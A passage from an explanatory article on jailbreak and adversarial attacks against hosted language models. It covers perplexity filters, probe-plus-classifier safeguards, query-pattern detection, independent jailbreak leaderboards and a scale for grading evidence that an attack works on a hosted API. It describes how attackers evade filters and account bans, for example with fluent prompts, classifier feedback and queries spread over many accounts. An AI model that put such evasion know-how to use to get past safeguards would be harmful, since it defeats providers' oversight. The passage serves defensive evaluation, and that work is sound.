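| Logging and review | Nobody is watching | Too late to stop the first success, but can prevent reuse | Can end the attack if the provider closes the account |

### Before the model reads the request

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. At one query per second, the label-only image attack that Ilyas and colleagues measured would typically take about a month per image. A rate limit does not stop a transferred input that works on the first try.

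Preprocessing is more of a problem for transfer. A text attack searches for particular tokens, but the attacker sends the API ordinary text, which the hosted model may split into different tokens. The provider can also rewrite the text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, proposed having another language model paraphrase each prompt. Ideally, the paraphrase keeps the meaning of an ordinary request but loses the tokens that make an adversarial suffix work. But paraphrasing can make the answers worse, so they thought it most realistic for prompts that another filter had already flagged.

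A hidden system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider, or the company running an application, puts before the user's message. An attacker computes the loss for one specific text, and adding instructions at the start changes the probability of every token that follows. A query attack is less affected because the hosted model's responses already reflect the hidden prompt, so the attacker can adapt to it without reading it.

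### Filters for gibberish

GCG suffixes look like nonsense, so an obvious defence is to measure how predictable a prompt is. A perplexity filter calculates the average negative log probability of the prompt's tokens and blocks the prompt if this is above a threshold:

$$\log \text{ppl}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here n is the number of tokens in prompt x. If a language model gives each token of a normal sentence a probability of 10%, the average is 2.3. For a suffix whose tokens each get a probability of 1 in 100,000, it is 11.5. But if that suffix is the last 20 tokens of a 200-token prompt, the average for the whole prompt is only about 3.2. So Jain and colleagues also tested a version that checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens, which keeps a long, normal request from lowering the average for a short stretch of nonsense.

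In 2023 tests on five open chat models, at most 1% of GCG suffixes got past the whole-prompt filter and none got past the windowed one. However, the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary prompts, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to refuse about one in ten harmless requests, but suggested that a provider could send flagged prompts for further checks or use them to identify malicious users.

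Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and changed GCG to look for suffixes that were both effective and predictable. The modified attack struggled to achieve both. Ten-token suffixes, the best length they tried, worked 52% of the time, but only 32% got past the windowed filter. This result depends on the optimisers of 2023, and the researchers left open whether stronger ones would do better.

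Attackers have also evaded perplexity filters by using fluent prompts, which have ordinary perplexity. Some of the readable prompts described earlier transferred to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 better than GCG suffixes did. Perplexity filters are therefore most useful against the gibberish that white-box attacks tend to produce, and much less useful against jailbreaks in general.

### Classifiers around the model

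Safeguard classifiers look for harmful content, whether or not the prompt is fluent. The most detailed public account of a recent system comes from its developer, Anthropic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two steps:

1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hosted model's own activations while the model reads the request and writes its reply. This costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.
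2. If the probe's score is above a threshold, a separate language model reads the request and the reply together. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the separate model, and stops the reply if the result is too high.

The previous system checked replies without access to the requests, and red-teamers (people paid to look for weaknesses) learned to exploit this. Their attacks also made the model less capable. Two of the attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, respectively.

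The paper compares four versions. It classifies an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
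| One classifier that reads request and reply | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that it needs less computation. The paper's main figure is a 40-fold reduction relative to the most compute-intensive version. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold.

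Anthropic measured the refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, by running the final system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The paper compares this with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for an earlier system. The paper's table shows a smaller improvement over the previous generation, and two intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

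Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This result is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the final system is more robust than the others. At the previous generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none if attempts are independent.

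Bounty programmes can also miss what more determined attackers would find. None of the paid participants found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and substantial effort.

GCG optimises a suffix against a surrogate for the model, but a transferred suffix must also get past a probe and a classifier that the attacker can't download. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and the separate classifier tended to overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. An input that gets past one is therefore less likely to get past the other. A query attack can still use the classifiers' decisions as feedback, as the UK AI Security Institute showed with an attack that used only flags.

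Developers can also make a classifier stricter. Anthropic writes that it gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 a larger safety margin than those for earlier models, accepting that this would block more harmless requests.

All of these classifiers screen for particular kinds of harm. An altered photograph that makes a model describe the wrong scene involves no forbidden request and no dangerous answer, so a weapons classifier is unlikely to block it. This may be one reason adversarial images still transfer to the newest hosted models while gibberish suffixes mostly fail.

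### Detecting long runs of similar queries

A query attack stands out because its queries resemble one another. Ilyas and colleagues use 50 slightly different copies of an image to estimate the gradient at each step, and PAL sends the target dozens of prompts that differ by one token. A provider can store a compact fingerprint of each recent query, compare new queries with the stored ones, and flag an account that sends too many near-duplicates. This method does not detect a transferred input that the attacker sends only once.

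Attackers can respond to detection by spreading their queries over many accounts, so that no single account looks suspicious, or by changing the input more between queries, which makes the feedback less precise. They can also do more of the search on a surrogate, where the provider can't see it, as PAL does. Each response has a drawback for the attacker, so detection can make a query attack harder even if it doesn't prevent it.

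Detection can also flag legitimate customers, because many of them send similar queries. A company that uses a model to read 10,000 invoices may send the same instructions 10,000 times with different numbers. A strict similarity rule would flag that company, so a provider probably has to combine similarity with other signs, such as how often the classifiers block the account's queries.

It is hard to tell from published attacks how much protection account bans provide, because researchers often work with the provider's permission. The UK AI Security Institute's accounts were exempt from bans, so its experiment tested the classifiers but not whether an ordinary customer could have sent hundreds of thousands of queries before being banned.

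### Changes between versions and routes

A provider can change a hosted model, its system prompt or its classifiers at any time, often without telling customers, so a test result applies only to the version tested on that date. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports that several models would try to persuade simulated users of harmful views. After telling the developers, FAR.AI found that the current version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did this much less, so the earlier result no longer applied even though the model's name had not changed.

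Developers can't do this with weights that people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test*, also by FAR.AI, describes a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 that someone had shared on social media. It worked without modification on the next model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and anyone with a copy of those weights can keep using it.

A new version of a hosted model may be safer in some areas but not others. FAR.AI compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and found that an expert's prompts produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more.

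A developer's raw API, its consumer app and a cloud reseller may all use the same weights with different system prompts, classifiers and logs. They may also give the attacker different amounts of control. Some of the techniques that FAR.AI catalogued involve changing the system prompt or inserting false earlier replies into the conversation, which an API often allows but a chat app usually doesn't. The app may also have filters that the raw API lacks. A result from one of these services is therefore only weak evidence about the others, and a paper that gives only the model's name leaves out much of what it tested.

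### Independent tests in 2026

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) was the broadest public comparison of hosted safeguards in mid-2026. It tested flagship models through their developers' APIs, using 1,500 attacks built from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

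The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area. They first ran every attack on a few requests, then tested only the promising attacks on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
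|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The $14,200 figure comes from the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method, not the amount FAR.AI spent. All the estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

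The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because it counts attacks that worked in at least one area.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less conclusive than they look. In a check against human labels, the automated judge missed 24% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of failures as successes. If the judge's misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score only about 73%, below the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as zero versus 385.

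None of these attacks came from gradients, which is the more important limit for judging white-box attacks. Timm and colleagues left out GCG and every other method that adapts its prompts to a target step by step, because running such searches across so many attacks and requests would have required too many resources. They say such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed prompts stop making progress.

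The results suggest that attackers had little need for gradients against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combinations of known techniques required few resources and often worked, so hiding the weights provided little protection against this kind of misuse. But these successes don't show that suffixes computed on open models transfer to either system.

The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are not direct evidence about gradient-based or query attacks. Experts with more time did break earlier models from both companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with developers on systems including GPT-5, Davies reported that the team had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, although better safeguards had made this much harder.

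More recent figures come from Gray Swan, which three of the GCG paper's researchers co-founded. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, they were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2% respectively.

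These percentages can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts. Gray Swan measures the chance that one attempt succeeds, while FAR.AI looked for a single method that works on most requests. A model could fail 1.4% of the time without having any universal jailbreak. At that rate, though, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts would be about 50%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

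Gray Swan gets its attacks from public contests. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. About one in four participants (1,179) broke at least one model. The success rate per message ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject because it also runs private evaluations for AI developers. The company says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full control over what it publishes (Gray Swan, 2026).

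Contestants can't compute gradients through a hosted model, but some may have practised on open ones, perhaps with gradient-based tools. The tracker's success rates therefore measure how well hosted safeguards resist skilled and persistent people, but not how much white-box methods contributed.

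## How to judge whether a published result is an exploit against a hosted API

A published result is an exploit against a hosted API if an ordinary customer could have used it on that service to get the unwanted output. Few papers state plainly whether their results meet this test, so the reader must infer it from the methods. The questions below are in order because an early answer, such as that the researchers never queried the service, can make the later ones unnecessary.

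### What access did each step use?

Preparing an attack can require more access than carrying it out. Researchers compute candidate inputs, tune the settings and pick the best candidate before sending it, and "black-box" may describe only the sending. Suppose they compute 50 suffixes on an open model, try each on 20 requests to a hosted model and publish the best one. Finding that suffix took 1,000 queries, all visible to the provider, even though using it takes only one.

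In the fine-tuning attack on Gemini, Labunets and colleagues needed a developer account to search for an injection. An attacker using the finished injection would need only a web page, email or code file that the victim's model was going to read. Both steps were open to the public, but a provider could block either one separately.

Unequal access can also make a new attack look better than an old one. In their survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya and colleagues added surrogate models to a query attack that had come out weaker in another paper's comparison. With that change, the paper's claim to have the better attack no longer held.

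### Did the researchers query the named service?

The reader needs to know whose API the researchers used, which model version it was running and on what date, because a model's name doesn't identify a service. This especially matters for open-weight models, whose weights the developer, other companies and the researchers themselves can all run.

Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested a model from Moonshot AI through two hosted APIs. The first was Moonshot's own service with its filter active, and the second was another company's service running the official weights without that filter. Only the first could show how well Moonshot's service resists attack. The model's reasoning was also on in the first set-up and off in the second, so any difference between the results can't be attributed to the filter alone.

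### Did the researchers fix the input beforehand?

Researchers will overstate an input's success rate if they choose it because it worked on the target and then report its result from the same test. Suppose ten suffixes each have a true success rate of 10%, and the researchers test each on 20 requests. There is about a 76% chance that at least one scores 20% or more by luck. If the researchers publish only that suffix, its apparent success rate is at least double the true one.

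The remedy is to choose the suffix on one set of requests and test it on another. Choosing the suffix by querying the target model is fair, since a real attacker could do it too. But it makes the method partly a query attack, so the paper should count the queries used to choose the suffix.

### How many attempts counted?

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

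$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 20% of the time will succeed at least once in four independent attempts 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). A reported success rate of 59% under best-of-four counting may therefore describe the same attack as a rate of 20% for a single attempt. Both figures are legitimate, but the higher one applies to an attacker who can check the replies and try again, and the lower one to an attacker with one chance, such as someone who plants a prompt injection in a single email.

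Attempts on the same request often aren't independent, so the formula can't reliably convert one figure into the other. In the *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tests described earlier, GCG succeeded on 12.7% of requests to GPT-4o at the first attempt and on 15% after several. Two independent attempts would have given about 24%. Evidently, the attack kept failing on most of the requests where it had failed at first.

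The number of requests matters as well. Ten successes on 50 requests is a 20% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 33%. If a rival attack succeeds on six of those 50 requests, the difference is too small to show that either attack is better.

Papers also differ in how much computing they allow each attack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) complain that each new gradient attack seems to beat the last because researchers use different set-ups and different numbers of calls to the model, so they built a common test for fair comparison. Suya and colleagues similarly want papers to account for the time an attack spends computing on the attacker's own machine, which a query count leaves out.

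### What was the rate without the attack?

The baseline has to use the same requests, judge and number of attempts as the attack. Suppose a model complies with a plain request 8% of the time, and a paper reports that its attack succeeds within ten attempts 60% of the time. Ten independent tries at the plain request would succeed at least once 57% of the time, so the real gain could be as little as 3 percentage points, rather than the 52 points suggested by comparing the attack with a single plain request.

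If the paper claims that gradients or leaked scores made the attack work, it also needs a control without them, such as the search with random feedback that Labunets and colleagues ran.

### Who judged success, and was the output useful?

A judge's mistakes matter most when attacks rarely work, as is now common on the best-defended models. Take an attack with a true success rate of 2%, and a judge that catches 90% of real successes but wrongly counts 5% of failures. The reported rate will be

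$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.067$$

or 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the counted successes will be mistakes. The same judge would do little harm to a measurement of a 60% attack, where it would report 56%. A reported rate of a few percent therefore needs a human check of the supposed successes, which is cheap because there are so few of them.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models are less clearly defined than earlier problems in the field, and harder to solve and evaluate. With images, a program can check that no pixel changed too much and that the model mislabeled the image, but whether a reply is harmful enough to count as a jailbreak is a matter of opinion.

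Even a reply that everyone agrees is harmful may not help an attacker. In July 2026, the security company Mindgard jailbroke two of Moonshot's Kimi models and got them to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. According to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, the researchers didn't establish whether the information would work. Their result is useful evidence that the refusals failed, but it doesn't show that the models gave anyone a dangerous ability.

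### Were screening and account enforcement active?

A test with the provider's filters switched off measures only the model, not the full service. Account enforcement is easier to overlook because it has almost no effect on a single request. Suppose each query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the account closed. A transferred input that works on the first try has a 99.9% chance of getting through before the account is closed. A query attack that needs 5,000 queries has about a 0.7% chance of finishing on one account, so the attacker would have to keep opening new ones.

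Some query attacks are hard for the provider to notice. Labunets and colleagues ran all their experiments through Google's standard developer interface and report that their fine-tuning jobs looked the same as ordinary ones from the provider's side. Papers should state whether the accounts were ordinary or exempt from bans, whether the provider had agreed to the test, and whether it suspended any accounts.

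### Has anyone repeated it?

Researchers tend to publish attacks that worked. If 20 teams each test a useless attack and accept a 5% risk of a false positive, on average one of them will find a statistically significant effect, and that team is the most likely to write a paper.

Nobody can exactly repeat an experiment on a retired hosted version, and researchers often withhold the inputs that worked. The best substitute is to run the whole method again on the current version with new requests. If it fails, the original result may still have been correct, but the attack doesn't count as a current exploit.

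### Grades of evidence

These answers place a result on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Grade | What the researchers have shown | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A white-box result on an open model | That model has the weakness |
| 2 | The same input works on other models that the researchers run themselves | The weakness isn't specific to one set of weights |
| 3 | At least one success on a named hosted service | The service has produced the unwanted output |
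| 4 | A success rate on a named service at a known time, with the number of attempts and a baseline or control | How well the attack worked on that service |
| 5 | A grade 4 result from an ordinary account, with the provider's screening and enforcement active | A customer could have used the attack at the time |
| 6 | A grade 5 result that other researchers have repeated on the current service | A customer can probably use the attack now |

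A result gets the highest grade whose conditions it fully meets. A paper that reports a 90% success rate on a hosted model but omits the number of attempts gets a 3. A query attack can start at grade 3 or higher because it needs no open model.

The grades measure how good the evidence is, not how dangerous the attack is. A grade 1 attack on a model that thousands of companies run could do more damage than a grade 6 attack that makes a chatbot swear. A grade 6 result also drops to grade 5 when the provider changes its service, until someone reproduces it on the changed service.

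### Five results graded

Four of the five results in the table appeared in earlier sections. The fifth is FAR.AI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Moonshot model from October 2026. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% under attack.

| Result | Grade | Verdict | Main reason |
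|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (Zou and colleagues) | 4 | A real exploit in 2023, now history | The suffixes beat a measured baseline on hosted models, but those models are several generations old |
| *Claudini* | 1 | Not an exploit against a hosted API | The researchers computed the suffixes with the target's own gradients |
| Fun-tuning (Labunets and colleagues) | 5 | An exploit until April 2025 | The attack ran through an interface open to any developer, which Google has since restricted |
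| Commercial vision platforms (Mao and colleagues) | 4 | A real exploit in 2022, though weak on average | The researchers sent precomputed images to four named services and measured the results |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (FAR.AI) | Between 1 and 4 | A serious weakness in the model, but unproven against Moonshot's own API | FAR.AI's summary doesn't state which route the test used |

Zou and colleagues also got harmful replies through the public interfaces to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, so one could argue for giving GCG a 5. But those were individual examples, and it isn't clear what screening was in place for the models on which they measured success rates.

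The grade for Fun-tuning applies to the Gemini API, not to products built on it. Labunets and colleagues never used their injections on real victims. Their access was also grey-box, so the result shows that hiding the weights isn't enough to prevent an attack if the provider reveals the loss, but not that a white-box attack carries over to a hosted API.

Mao and colleagues also considered attackers who keep a pool of images known to transfer well. The weak average is less relevant to these attackers.

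We can't tell from the dates how FAR.AI accessed Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot made the model available through its API on 23 October. The weights weren't public then, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot published them on 4 November, according to an article about Huawei's support for the model on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). FAR.AI's post is from 9 November, so the researchers could have used Moonshot's API, downloaded the weights or paid another company that was running them. FAR.AI tested models through their developers' APIs for its July leaderboard, which makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that it used Moonshot's API for Kimi.

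If the test did run on Moonshot's API, the result could earn a 4, because it includes a baseline and a very large gain. Repeating the attack there from an ordinary account would settle the question. Whether the attack went through the API matters less for the public than for the grade, because anyone with enough hardware can now run Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* without Moonshot's filters. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that once the files circulate widely, a developer is also less able to restrict access or monitor use.

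### Why failed transfer doesn't show that a service is secure

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a failed attack as proof of safety. Suppose researchers send an attack to a hosted model 50 times and it never works. The highest true success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the p that solves

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05$$

which is about 5.8%. At any higher rate, the researchers would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. A quick approximation for n failures in a row is 3/n, or 6% here.

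An attacker whose attempts succeeded independently 5.8% of the time would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 12 tries. The researchers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%.

That limit also applies only to the attack the researchers tested. Fifty failed requests with the same GCG suffix may show that this suffix is useless, but they provide very little evidence about a suffix from a better surrogate or a prompt in plain English. A bug in the researchers' code could also produce 50 failures. They can rule this out with a positive control, by checking that the same code succeeds against a model known to be vulnerable.

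Published defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write that later evaluations found flaws in most of the past decade's seemingly effective defences, and warn that language model research risks repeating the pattern. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made a similar case for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They attacked recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, many of which had looked nearly perfect in their designers' tests, and got past most by adapting the attack to each one.

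Experts can misjudge a real product in the same way. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities but at first believed that the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more analysis, the team combined them with a prompt injection into an attack that worked about half the time.

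The CAISI team had early access that ordinary customers don't have, and used it to learn how the system worked. But it attacked the released product, and OpenAI fixed a problem that less persistent testers would have missed.

Failed attacks are informative when the testers tried hard and reported how hard they tried. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower bound on cost for the two models FAR.AI couldn't break, which is much more useful than reporting only that the attack failed.

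### Whether gradient attacks matter in practice

Some security researchers doubt that gradient attacks matter outside the laboratory. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against more sophisticated attacks. They base this on three industry case studies and a review of recent papers from leading security conferences. On the paper's website, they add that practitioners remain sceptical of the field despite thousands of papers on the vulnerability of machine learning.

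*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that look for intruders in network traffic. An outsider doesn't have the system's gradients and usually can't query it. The measurements it uses are also closely related, so an attacker can't change each one freely, as they could with pixels. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there was no concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

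That observation is weaker than it sounds because a defender sees only the finished input. An attacker who computes an adversarial image at home and sends it once leaves the provider no record of the gradients, and the provider might not notice the attack. A GCG suffix is easier to recognise, but a readable prompt could come from a person, a gradient search on an open model or another language model. The lack of evidence is still informative because companies investigate successful attacks, but it can't establish how rare gradient attacks are.

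Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real adversaries may not compute them, and models an attacker who runs a search like GCG's but picks the changes to test at random. Random searches of this kind did fairly well in the tests on Llama-2-7B described earlier. So even if Apruzzese and colleagues are right about gradients, the search methods that researchers developed alongside gradient-based ones could still help attackers.

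Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to describe attackers by what an attack would cost them. Comparing costs also shows when their conclusion might stop holding. Suppose a handwritten jailbreak costs $1 per attempt and works 5% of the time, so each success costs $20 on average. A gradient attack that costs $200 per attempt and works 20% of the time costs $1,000 per success, so no sensible attacker would choose it. Now suppose a new safeguard cuts the handwritten jailbreak's success rate to 0.05% without affecting the gradient attack. The handwritten jailbreak then costs $2,000 per success, which makes the gradient attack cheaper.

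The numbers are invented, and a good safeguard would probably make both methods less effective. They still illustrate how attackers' preference for simple tactics depends partly on how well those tactics work. Simple tactics were still enough for two of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but attackers have more reason to try methods that take more resources against the other two.

Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems. With white-box access to the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal activations and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. The paper's argument doesn't depend on attackers having the same access, because an audit is meant to find weaknesses before anyone else does, including ones an attacker might later reach by another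 route.

The two positions conflict more over where to spend money than over facts. A company with a limited security budget might do better to block the jailbreaks people are already sharing than to defend against gradient attacks that nobody has been seen using. *A No-Defense Defense* makes this point about intrusion detection, where most defences against gradient attacks are expensive and bring little return. Zou and colleagues, who take the other side, concede that computer vision developers almost never use the best defences against adversarial examples, because these take too much computation, make the model less accurate on ordinary images and usually stop only a narrow class of attacks.

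Testing, however, costs much less than defending. A developer can run a gradient attack on its own model, paying only for computing time. If the attack succeeds, the developer can check whether the full service blocks the same input and decide whether the weakness is worth fixing. Apruzzese and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to call a white-box result an exploit, but it doesn't justify skipping the test.

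A developer also can't assume that its model's weights will stay hidden. Kimi K3.1 Pro was first available only through an API, but twelve days later anyone could download the weights and compute the model's gradients.
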